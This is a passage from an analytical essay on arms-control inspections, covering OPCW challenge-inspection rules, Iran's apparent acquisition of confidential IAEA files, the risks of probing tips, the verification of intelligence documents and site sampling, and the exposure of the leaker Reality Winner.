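The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due 30 days after the inspection and goes to every member state. The Secretariat keeps the detailed evidence in an appendix.

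The Council then considers whether there was a violation, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the inspection's cost. It can also take more general measures and make recommendations to the full membership, but this payment is the only penalty that the Chemical Weapons Convention attaches specifically to abuse. Having to pay for some flights and laboratory work would hardly deter a government that wanted to see inside a missile factory.

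Embarrassment is likely to deter more, but it may deter the wrong governments. A government that requests an inspection in good faith on a mistaken tip will face questions about abuse when nothing is found, while one that uses a true tip as a pretext for spying can defend its request by pointing to the violation.

### Guarding the files

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, governs how the organisation handles secrets from inspectors and governments. The OPCW sorts them into three classes according to the damage that disclosure could do. "Restricted" information, such as routine confidential letters, would be harmful if it leaked. "Protected" information, which includes plans for inspections, could do substantial damage. "Highly Protected" information could do serious damage, and can include samples, photographs of a site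 and especially sensitive information from a government. Whatever their clearance, staff may see only what they need for their work, as set out in a written description of each post.

Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Employees also have a duty, with no end date, not to disclose confidential information. If a member state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate promptly and can discipline the offender. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive the offender's immunity, which would allow a national court to try the case. The OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff.

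The annex was written mainly with the hosts of inspections in mind. A state can have information treated as confidential if the information came from that state and concerns it. A tip from one state about another fails this test, so the annex protects it only if the director-general judges that disclosure would do harm. The OPCW policy partly fills this gap by letting a government choose the initial classification of confidential information it provides, and by counting damage to individual citizens as a reason for secrecy. Neither the annex's definition nor the policy's harm test gives an insider a say in who reads the report.

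Another rule designed to reassure hosts could endanger sources. The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about activities there, so the government learns who will have access. If it is hiding something, its security service then knows whom to watch or try to recruit.

### Why has nobody requested one?

As of 7 July 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested an investigation of alleged use, the companion procedure for attacks, either. This was despite suspicions of violations, including in Syria. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) discussed the Syrian case after a gas attack on the town of Douma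 killed about 43 people in April 2018, and called such a request uncharted territory.

The best-documented explanation is that members had quieter alternatives. They asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead, and the OPCW lists operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. A state that believes someone has used poison on its own territory can invite inspectors in and has no need to compel access. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the Executive Council to investigate alleged Russian attacks on its troops, according to a Reuters report reprinted by CBW Magazine (2025). By March 2026 the Secretariat had committed to providing expertise for Ukraine's own effort to identify the perpetrators, a commitment that the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed.

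An invitation does not help with a stockpile inside the accused state. The Washington Post has reported, based on leaked videos, documents and messages, that Sudan's authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and drew up target lists. In response, some members asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) quoted the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, who told members that November that the OPCW had offered technical help and urged any state with relevant information to share it.

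Under the formal clarification procedure, the Council forwards a state's question within 24 hours, and the accused state has ten days to reply. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that asked can request a special session of all members. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France followed up a joint request of 5 March 2026 on 4 May, exactly 60 days later, though the timing may be a coincidence. A question commits the accuser to much less than an inspection does, but it also gives a state with a hidden stockpile ten days to move it without inspectors present.

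Governments may plausibly prefer asking a question to requesting an inspection because they fear exposing intelligence to those who read the request. Carnegie and Carson describe this disclosure dilemma. But it cannot explain every case, because governments sometimes publicise what they know. Four days before Ukraine's request, Dutch and German intelligence agencies announced that they had evidence of widespread Russian use of banned chemicals.

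Members may also fear retaliation. An accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of a defence plant in the accuser's country, and the Council would need 31 votes to stop it. No request is on record, so nobody knows whether an accused state would do this.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, emphasize political risk, arguing that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. That fits Syria, which had Russia's support. Under the voting rule, Russia could not have blocked an inspection on its own, but it could have made a request unpleasant in other ways and resisted any penalty afterwards. An accuser would have risked a quarrel with Moscow for an inspection that might start five days late and find nothing. When stockpiles are hidden, the prospect of failing in public probably deters members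 from requesting inspections at least as much as the danger to sources does, but governments that consider a request and drop it seldom explain why.

The long disuse of challenge inspections also has practical effects. A request must name a point of entry, yet 51 states had not designated one by May 2025, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies for its inspection teams. Inspectors normally serve no more than seven years, so people train for challenge inspections and leave without ever seeing one.

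### A car park in The Hague

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians with a rented car outside a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch defence ministry, which made the case public that October, said the men were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports, and the boot of the car held equipment for getting into the OPCW's wireless network from outside. The Dutch kept the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow the same day.

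Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as "spy mania". The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the four had been on a routine trip and had not hidden from anyone. He disputed the alleged purpose of the visit but not that it had taken place.

The OPCW was then dealing with the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, and with the attack on Douma, which had happened less than a week earlier. Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning, and Western governments blamed Russia's ally Syria for the attack. An intelligence service that got into the OPCW's network might have learned what the inspectors knew, and perhaps who had told them, without having to file a tip to find out.

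The Confidentiality Annex mostly addresses the risk that employees will disclose confidential information. Secrecy agreements and the threat of losing immunity do not deter a foreign officer operating from a parked car, and the need-to-know rule helps only if the computers enforce it. In this case, the intelligence service of the Netherlands, where the OPCW has its headquarters, protected the organization. The Netherlands is also a member of the treaty, and its intelligence agencies were among those that publicly accused Russia in 2025.

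## Iran and the inspectors' files: learning what inspectors know

Iranian records from 2004 to 2006 show more about what a government does with an inspectorate's files than the Russian case does, because the Dutch caught the Russians while they were still in the car park. The IAEA was then investigating signs that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, and some of the officials under investigation were reading the agency's confidential papers.

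### The Arak paper

In January 2018 Israeli agents seized more than 100,000 documents from an archive in Tehran, including some IAEA reports. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), a Wall Street Journal article, described how Iranian officials annotated the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. According to the article, several Iranian notes credited "intelligence methods" for obtaining the reports. That could mean a spy in the agency's Vienna headquarters, a hacked computer or a diplomat who passed the reports on.

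The best-described paper concerns Arak, where Iran had a plant for making heavy water for a type of reactor that also produces plutonium. On 19 May 2004 Iranian intelligence circulated an internal IAEA report among senior officials to prepare them for an inspection there three days later. According to Ynetnews's summary of the Journal's account, the report contained detailed satellite images, evidence from open sources and 18 questions the inspectors planned to ask. One recipient, the defence minister Ali Shamkhani, got scans of 27 classified pages.

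The Jerusalem Post's *Iran nuclear files Mossad seized in 2018 included stolen IAEA records* gives more examples. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led the weapons work, and one of his deputies received a 114-page set of IAEA reports on uranium conversion and on nuclear material from China. Another IAEA document contained questions about "Green Salt", a suspected project to make an intermediate material for enrichment. An Iranian record described the steps officials had taken to keep a container of radiation-monitoring equipment away from the inspectors.

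All this reached the public through Israeli intelligence, which could choose the papers it showed to reporters. The story appeared while world powers were negotiating with Iran to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, and Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, immediately used it to demand action from the IAEA's Board of Governors. But outside experts have seen parts of the archive and taken it seriously. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded from it in 2019 that Iran's nuclear work had gone further than outsiders had understood. The papers the Journal saw were not public at the time, and the accounts of them do not compare Iran's answers at Arak with the 18 questions, so it is not known how much the leak helped Iran on that visit.

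### What a list of questions is worth

David Albright, a former inspector who now runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Journal that the files could help Iran admit what the agency already knew, volunteer what the agency would soon find out anyway, and "better hide what the IAEA does not yet know".

An inspector may ask a question to learn something or to test whether the host is lying, and the host normally cannot tell which. Suppose inspectors ask 18 questions and can already check the answers to three. A host who lies in six answers, without knowing which three can be checked, has about a 73 per cent chance of telling at least one lie the inspectors can catch. A host who has read the inspectors' file can tell six lies on questions they are less likely to be able to check, and if the file is complete, the chance falls to zero.

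The host can also learn from what inspectors don't ask. If they have 18 questions about Arak and none about a nearby workshop, the host may reasonably worry less about the workshop.

Questionnaires for spies give away information in the same way. A wartime intelligence service might ask its agent in an enemy port how deep the harbour is and whether nets protect the ships. If the agent has secretly changed sides, the enemy learns that the service probably lacks those two facts, and may guess that it is considering an attack. These inferences can be wrong, because a careful service also asks questions it can already answer, to test the agent. Someone reading an inspectorate's questions faces the same doubt unless the inspectors attach their evidence.

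The list of questions for Arak had images and open-source material attached. The list alone would have told Iran what the inspectors would ask, but the attachments also showed officials how the inspectors knew and how much they could prove. The people who write the questions need that evidence, but the inspector who carries the list to the site may not, and compartmentalization is meant to separate the two. It would have limited what one stolen paper revealed, though a spy among the people who wrote the questions could still have taken everything.

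### A company that closed twice

The best evidence of a falsified record concerns the Gchine uranium mine in southern Iran. Iran told the IAEA that the mine had always been civilian, and that a company called Kimia Maadan had worked on the processing plant there for Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation until June 2003. *Gchine Coverup* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) examines a company record from the Tehran archive that contradicts this. According to its typed text, the company dissolved on 22 December 2001, and the registry announced this on 7 February 2002. Someone had written new dates, 22 May and 8 June 2003, above the typed ones in blue ink. Iran told the IAEA that the company left the register on 8 June 2003.

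The writer had kept the days of the Iranian calendar dates but changed every month to the third and the year from 80 to 82. The announcement's serial number, however, was unchanged. It was one higher than the number of another company's announcement from 7 February 2002, and announcements from 8 June 2003 had much lower numbers. Albright and Burkhard concluded that the typed dates were probably true, or at least closer to the truth. Having the IAEA's questions in advance would not have prevented this mistake, because the forger had no reason to think anyone would check the serial number.

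The Jerusalem Post adds that a senior official pressed Fakhrizadeh to invent a "scenario" to explain the altered registration to the agency. The dates don't establish that this was a direct result of the leaked papers. Albright and Burkhard could not determine when the record was altered, and they report that Iranian leaders had already decided in 2003 to pass the mine off as civilian, a year before the Arak paper circulated. The leaks probably helped officials maintain and adjust a story they had already begun to tell.

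### Iran's denial and the agency's finding

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that May, Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, dismissed the accusation of spying on the IAEA. "Unfortunately, the Zionists are spreading lies, lots of lies," he said. The Media Line's *Bennett Releases Nuclear Documents Stolen From Iran* reports that Bennett responded a few days later by publishing some of the documents online. He said they totaled hundreds of pages and bore the stamp of Iran's intelligence ministry and handwritten notes. Amir-Abdollahian's denial, as quoted, did not address any particular page.

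Three years later, the IAEA made its own accusation, telling member states in a confidential report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this "dates to a few years ago" and was "bad", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

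Iran replied within days in a formal note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the passage slander "without presenting any substantiated proof or document" and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

It is not certain that the agency meant the papers of 2004–06. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, say that the documents included questions for upcoming inspections, which fits the Arak paper, and that the agency did not explain how Iran got them. They also say the IAEA has the whole Tehran archive, so its evidence may come partly from the same Israeli seizure. When a reporter asked Grossi whether the documents were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and handed over, he said no and added that the agency had received documents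 from member states and made its own assessments. His answer can be read in several ways.

Even if the evidence came from Israel, the IAEA's finding has independent value because the agency can compare a supposed IAEA paper with its own files. Israel could not easily fool the agency about what IAEA inspectors had written in 2004. It could more easily mislead the agency about who in Tehran had read the paper, since that depends on the Persian notes and stamps. That Iran held confidential IAEA documents is now about as well established as it can be without a confession, but how the documents reached Tehran is less certain.

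### Iran's charge that the agency leaked to Israel

Iran made the reverse accusation in June 2025. Its intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, announced that Iran had captured a large collection of Israeli nuclear secrets, but Mohammed's *Iran Claims to Have Seized Israeli Nuclear Documents, Offers No Evidence* notes that he offered no evidence. Two days later, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, an unnamed intelligence source told the Iranian news agency Fars that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of scientists who were later assassinated.

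The first documents that Iranian media published fell far short of this. They included emails in Hebrew and a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting, Iran International reported. Grossi did not yet run the agency, and ambassadors routinely ask for meetings. Other emails concerned panel discussions with an academic. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the material. The Israeli newspaper is hardly a neutral judge, but the description fits. One of Iran's own confidential letters, in an Israeli file, would have been far more persuasive.

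Khatib described the haul again that September. Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that he spoke of files on 189 Israeli experts and photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, which he took as a sign that Israel had spied on the agency. This differs from the June charge, because a government that gets everything it wants from a willing director general has less need to spy on him, although a cautious government might do both. The spying charge is also more plausible, since officials at international organisations already expect some members to break into their systems. It would make little difference to an Iranian engineer named in the agency's files whether Israel was given the name or stole it.

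Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and its military listed eleven nuclear scientists it had killed. Media reports bring the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. No published document shows that any of the names came from the IAEA. Israel had other sources, including the archive it took in 2018. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke about the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on television in April 2018, two and a half years before assassins killed him. Israel could have managed without information from inspections, though it may still have used some.

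The complaint in Iran's formal note is easier to support. Iran objects that the agency relied on material from Israel, an enemy it blames for sabotage and for killing its scientists. The IAEA does accept information from such sources. But the note goes too far in calling the main findings "entirely derived" from Israeli claims, because inspectors also found man-made uranium particles at three of the four sites. Iran blames sabotage for the particles at two of them.

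The note also complains that the agency's report raised matters the agency had never put to Iran, such as uranium cylinders it believed had been at a site called Varamin. The note argues that if the agency had a certain photograph and did not show it to Iran, the agency was the one failing to cooperate. This objection is fair, because the system expects an accused state to explain itself, and no state can explain evidence it hasn't seen. But an agency that believed Iran had been collecting its question lists also had good reason to withhold some evidence.

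### Inspections since the war

According to Iran's note, the IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024. After the 12-day war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. France, Germany and Britain soon condemned threats against Grossi. According to an IAEA (2025) report, the agency offered to discuss new inspection procedures that would take Iran's security concerns into account, as long as they stayed within the existing agreement.

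According to Sentinel Colorado, by February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited the bombed sites. Iran wrote to the agency that month that normal inspection had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

A new war began on 28 February. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Most of the inspections did not take place. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and Grossi asked the Council in October for immediate access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, which covers the agency's report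 of 13 November, stated that before the bombing Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb, and that the agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

When the Board met the following week, Grossi told it that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a statement to member states the day before, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably hear what inspectors found, and that there was no "solid guarantee" that this information would not be used for further attacks.

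This argument does not depend on the unproven charges about leaks. The Board receives the agency's reports, the United States sits on the Board, and the United States is at war with Iran. Inspectors need to know where the missing uranium is, and so does anyone choosing targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the security requirement fails. However, Iran would also have every reason to make this argument if it had moved the uranium to build a bomb, and outsiders cannot tell from its refusal which explanation is true.

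Iran's statement also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about its nuclear programme. Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026) says the offer covers facilities, equipment and "associated personnel", including scientists. Washington is trying to buy privately, during a war, much of the information it wants inspectors to establish openly. An Iranian who wanted to tell only the IAEA would now find it very hard to convince a court in Tehran that this was not spying.

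### The probing tip

A government that cannot steal an inspectorate's file can send it a probing tip instead, perhaps through somebody else, and watch the reaction.

Take an invented state with a secret site. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that inspectors know about the site. It files a tip that touches on the subject and waits for an informed follow-up, meaning a question that mentions something the tip left out. If the inspectors know about the site, the chance of such a follow-up is 0.8. If they don't, it is 0.2, because they may guess well or have something else in mind. In 100 such cases, on average, the results would be:

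| | Informed follow-up | No informed follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors know | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Inspectors do not know | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The state's estimate starts at 30 per cent. It rises to 24/38, or about 63 per cent, after a follow-up and falls to 6/62, or about 10 per cent, after silence.

Suppose the state will empty the site if it thinks discovery is more likely than not. Without the probe it stays put, which is a mistake in 30 cases out of 100. With the probe it makes 20 mistakes. In six cases it hears nothing and wrongly stays put, and in 14 it empties a site that nobody had found, using lorries that a satellite might photograph. The probe helps, but less than the rise in the estimated chance of discovery from 30 to 63 per cent might suggest.

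A second probe would help more if its result were independent of the first. Two informed follow-ups would take the estimate to about 87 per cent. The same few people would probably handle both tips, though, and might start to wonder who was sending them.

The state also has to know how the inspectorate behaves. An inspectorate that pursues only what is new to it would react more strongly when it knew nothing, so a state that assumed the opposite would draw the wrong conclusion. A real government could only guess at the 0.8 and 0.2 unless it had already penetrated the inspectorate, in which case it would hardly need the probe. A tip about a real secret can also give the secret away, since in 70 of the 100 cases the state has told inspectors who knew nothing where to look.

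These drawbacks may be one reason why the cases from Germany, Iraq and Iran include no confirmed probing tip. The accounts describe informants, thieves, eavesdroppers and forgers, but nobody shown to have filed a tip in order to study the response. The nearest candidate is the forged letter faxed to the IAEA in April 1995. The sender could have learned something from how quickly the agency spotted the fake, but a wish to incriminate Iraq explains the letter at least as well. A successful probe would look like any other tip that led nowhere, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. But the Arak paper shows that a government under investigation valued the information a probe is meant to obtain.

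### What identical responses cost

If the inspectorate responds the same way whether or not it knows about the site, the state's estimate stays at 30 per cent. Just making the responses more alike also helps. If the chance of a follow-up were 0.6 when the inspectorate knew and 0.4 when it didn't, instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate would move only to 39 per cent after a follow-up and 22 per cent after silence.

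An inspectorate could respond identically to every correspondent without staying silent. It could send each one the same acknowledgement after the same delay, ask the same basic questions about where and when the person saw something and how they came to see it, and then investigate out of sight. But inspectors who know nothing can ask a well-informed question only by luck, so in practice inspectors who do know something must write as if they did not to keep the responses identical.

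Inspectors who answer a tip with a form letter can't ask their best questions. Suppose an engineer reports a strange pipe leaving one building, and the inspectors already suspect a second building nearby. The most useful question is whether the pipe runs to the second building, but someone posing as a source to find out what the inspectors know would also learn the most from it. So the engineer, who may have only a few days in which it is safe to reply, gets a form letter. Some people who receive one will conclude that nobody is interested and take what they know to a newspaper, or to a foreign government that pays.

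Sending the same basic questions to everybody also takes staff. If an inspectorate received 200 tips a year and spent three working days following up each, it would need nearly three full-time analysts. If only 20 of the tips deserved the effort, one analyst could handle them in about three months. Following up no tips would also treat everyone the same and take less staff time, but it would leave many honest tips without enough detail to use.

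Governments that send tips would also object. Under a strict rule of identical responses, Blix would have had to stop giving them the rough feedback he considered reasonable, because a government with a bad motive would have received it too.

The hardest part comes after the letter, because inspectors who know about a secret site eventually have to ask for access, and a state that sent a probe will be watching for that too. Inspectors can delay the request until a visit looks routine, but this gives the state more time to finish its work or move it. Or they can make so many other visits that one more attracts no notice, as UNMOVIC's many routine visits partly allowed it to do in 2003. In Iran at the end of 2026, with inspectors confined to Bushehr, Tehran would immediately know from a request to see an unlisted workshop that somebody had mentioned it.

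## Checking a report without warning the accused or exposing the source

In 2005 American officials began briefing the IAEA on documents that appeared to come from inside an Iranian weapons programme. The documents described the Green Salt project, tests of high explosives, and work on fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead into a missile's nose cone. The agency called these activities the "alleged studies" and spent ten years trying to establish how much of the account was true. It could make little progress without questioning Iran, which responded by asking to see the documents.

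### The dispute over copies

In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei regretted that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and that he had no permission to give Iran copies. Inspectors did show Iranian officials some of the papers at meetings in 2008. Iran said that the documents were "forged" or "fabricated" and that it had done none of the work they described.

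Forgery was a reasonable worry. An electronic file has no ink or paper for a laboratory to examine. Hibbs (2012) adds in *Intel Inside* that a government will degrade a photograph before handing it to the agency, which makes the picture harder to authenticate. Degrading the photograph protects the provider's methods but also removes some of the signs that would expose a fake.

Iran and the IAEA disagreed about one letter in particular. The agency's copy had handwritten notes connecting it to the suspected weapons work. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), which takes Iran's side, reports that Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, showed an IAEA team in Tehran the original, which had no notes, in January 2008. Iran took this to mean that somebody had added the notes to a harmless letter. The agency confirmed in August 2009 that it had seen the original,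 but concluded instead that the letter's existence "demonstrates a direct link" between Iran and the documentation.

I doubt that the letter can settle the matter either way, and it is easy to see why each side thought it did.

A forger with a stolen letter could have added the handwritten notes, but an official could also have written them on an office copy while the original stayed unmarked in a file. Comparing the handwriting with that of the supposed writer might have helped, but only if the providers released a good image and Iran supplied authentic samples. Comparing the annotated letter with the unmarked one did show that whoever supplied the papers had access to at least one piece of genuine Iranian correspondence.

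### Should the accused see the evidence?

ElBaradei wanted to show Iran more of the documents and called on the states that had supplied them to allow it. By August 2009 the agency was reporting that the restrictions on sharing them made further progress difficult.

Sharing a document with the accused state is fairer, because the state suffers if it fails to rebut it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA* (2008) reported the agency's statement that, without answers about the alleged studies, it could not give "credible assurance" that Iran's programme was peaceful. Sharing is also practical, because the accused state often holds the best material for testing a tip. Only Iran, for example, could produce the clean original of the letter.

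According to Hibbs, Russian diplomats called the agency's approach "intelligence-driven", and Moscow worried that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover for interfering in countries friendly to Russia. Members of the Board of Governors who have not seen the evidence have to decide whom to trust, and many will trust their allies.

The main argument against sharing the papers is the danger to the source. If an official scribbled notes on one copy of a letter and that copy leaked, Iran would only need to work out whose desk it came from, and the possible sources might all work in a single office. The notes that made the letter incriminating also made it dangerous to hand over. Iran would also have learned from the papers how much the agency could prove, which it was already trying to find out from stolen IAEA files.

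Iran could have answered many of the agency's questions without copies of the documents. It knew whether a named engineer existed and whether a named workshop had bought a particular machine. ElBaradei made this point in the statement in which he asked for permission to share the documents, saying Iran should explain which information was correct and which was fabricated or had an innocent use. The agency later complained that Iran's replies dealt more with the form of the documents than with their substance.

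That complaint seems fair, but it applies less well to entirely invented allegations, because a state can hardly produce records of a meeting that never took place.

Some of the secrecy may have had little to do with protecting sources. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear-yield calculations, leaked by officials from a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs concluded from his conversations that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, would not confirm or deny that the agency knew of it. It isn't public whether the leakers' government had also given the IAEA the graph. If it had, it could hardly argue that showing the graph to Iran would endanger anybody, since Iran could now see it in the news.

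The agency eventually relied on corroboration. Its November 2011 report described more than a thousand pages of documents, information from over ten member states, and the agency's own interviews and inquiries into Iranian purchases. The agency found this material broadly consistent. That is good evidence, but weaker than independent reports from that many states would be, because several governments may have been repeating the same source.

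In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards, but that the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some technical skills. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) dispute that the work was so limited, using papers from the archive that Israel seized in 2018. They also found an apparent match between the archive and the older intelligence. IAEA reports had mentioned an Iranian "project 3.14" for shaping uranium metal, and the archive contained a "project 14/3". Groups of numbers can change places between Persian and English, and Persian uses a slash as a decimal point. The difference therefore looks more like an accident of translation than a forger's work, but both sets of papers came through governments hostile to Iran.

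### Two sites that changed before inspectors arrived

Investigators can still resolve questions about a document ten years later, but evidence in a building may not last that long. At two Iranian sites that the IAEA investigated, the evidence changed before inspectors could examine it. One was a building at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber. The other was a warehouse in Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran.

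| | Parchin | Turquzabad |
|---|---|---|
| Location becomes known | The IAEA identifies the building in March 2011 | Israel's prime minister names the site publicly on 27 September 2018 |
| Warning to Iran | The IAEA tells Iran which building it means in January 2012 | The theft of the archive in January 2018 probably alerts Iran |
| Changes in satellite images | Extensive work from February 2012 | Containers disappear during 2018 |
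| Sampling | 20 September 2015 | February 2019 |
| Result | Two particles of apparently man-made natural uranium | Particles of man-made natural uranium, and some with altered isotopes |

The timing of events at Parchin suggests that naming the building prompted Iran to alter the site. The agency's public report of November 2011 had already placed the chamber at Parchin, but it did not say which building in the large complex held it. Satellite images from February 2005 to January 2012 showed almost no activity at the building. After the agency named it and asked to visit, the images showed liquid running out of it, workers demolishing nearby structures and machines scraping away earth over a wide area. Iran later laid asphalt. It denied that any nuclear work had taken place at Parchin and gave ordinary explanations for the construction. A few months of images cannot rule out a coincidence.

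Amano entered the building 44 months after his agency had identified it to Iran. He found an empty hall with signs of recent renovation. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them. Critics disliked this arrangement, but Amano defended it as technically sound. The two uranium particles found in the samples were too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Yet neither the samples nor the images supported Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency reported that the work since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

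Albright and colleagues also describe a February 2002 contract for a tunnel in another part of the Parchin complex, which they think Iran intended for making the uranium parts of warheads. The papers they had do not mention uranium directly, so they infer this from the planned rooms, which included shops for reducing, melting and casting metal. The IAEA did not know the tunnel belonged to the weapons programme until the archive came to light, and Israeli officials said Israel had not known either. A commercial satellite photographed what looks like the tunnel excavator in July 2002. The picture was available for years, but nobody had told the analysts what it showed.

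Inspectors had somewhat more success at Turquzabad. In a speech at the United Nations, Benjamin Netanyahu gave the warehouse's address and said that Iran had already begun to clear it out. Amano responded that his agency did not take information from anyone at face value. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to places a state has not declared. About five months after the speech, inspectors took samples that contained processed uranium. The agency later assessed that some of the containers had left the site intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. In May 2025 it concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both there from 2009 to 2018.

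### What cleaning leaves behind

Inspectors look for uranium by wiping surfaces with cloth or collecting soil, and a laboratory then examines individual particles far too small to see. Anyone cleaning a site to hide uranium has to remove nearly all of these particles. Scrubbing away 99.9 per cent of a million particles on a floor still leaves a thousand in cracks, drains and dust.

The isotopes in a uranium particle can show part of its history. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, so a particle with more or less than that has usually been through an enrichment plant. Uranium-236 forms mainly in reactors. The laboratories found low-enriched particles containing uranium-236 in the samples from Turquzabad, as well as slightly depleted particles. These resembled particles that inspectors had previously found in Iran and traced to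 imported centrifuge parts.

The agency could not determine from the samples what had been in each container, where the containers had gone or who had moved them. Inspectors also cannot tell from a particle who brought it to a site, so Iran can blame sabotage. Explosive tests may also use a substitute metal and leave no uranium, so the poor result at Parchin does not rule out such tests in the building.

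Still, the samples made it easier to treat Iran fairly. The agency could describe its own laboratory results to Iran and ask for an explanation without revealing any Israeli intelligence. Old satellite images are useful for the same reason, and asphalt laid in 2013 could not alter a photograph taken in 2011.

### Six people who printed a report

An American case unrelated to arms control shows the danger to a source clearly, because the FBI set out its reasoning in court papers. In May 2017 The Intercept, an online news outlet, received by post a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The outlet did not know who had sent the report and, like an inspectorate that receives an anonymous document, needed to find out whether it was genuine.

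Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, an FBI agent's sworn account, describes two attempts to check it. On 24 May a reporter sent pictures of the document to a government contractor he knew and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta, Georgia, postmark. The contractor thought the document was a fake. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency that had produced the report and gave it a copy. The agency told the FBI on 1 June, and the contractor reported his own conversation to the agency the same day. These clues gradually reduced the anonymity set:

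| What investigators learned | Who could still be the source |
|---|---|
| Which report had leaked | Anyone with access to it |
| The pages had creases, so somebody had probably carried out a paper copy | People who had printed it |
| The agency's records of printing | Six people |
| E-mail contact between one of their desk computers and the outlet | Reality Winner |

Winner, a contractor at the agency's site in Georgia, lived in Augusta, so the postmark fitted her as well. The affidavit does not record where the other five lived.

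Investigators used the creases to decide which records to search first, but the creases didn't identify anyone. The e-mails were even less incriminating. Winner had written to the outlet at the end of March, apparently to ask for podcast transcripts, more than a month before the report existed. If one of the other five had been the podcast listener, the FBI might well have started with the wrong person. But Winner admitted on 3 June to printing the report and mailing it to the outlet, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017). A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

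The Intercept's editor conceded in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that the outlet's practices had fallen short of its own standards at several points. But The Intercept (2020) denied that its errors had led to Winner's arrest, citing a Washington Post judgement that her own mistakes would probably have exposed her anyway.

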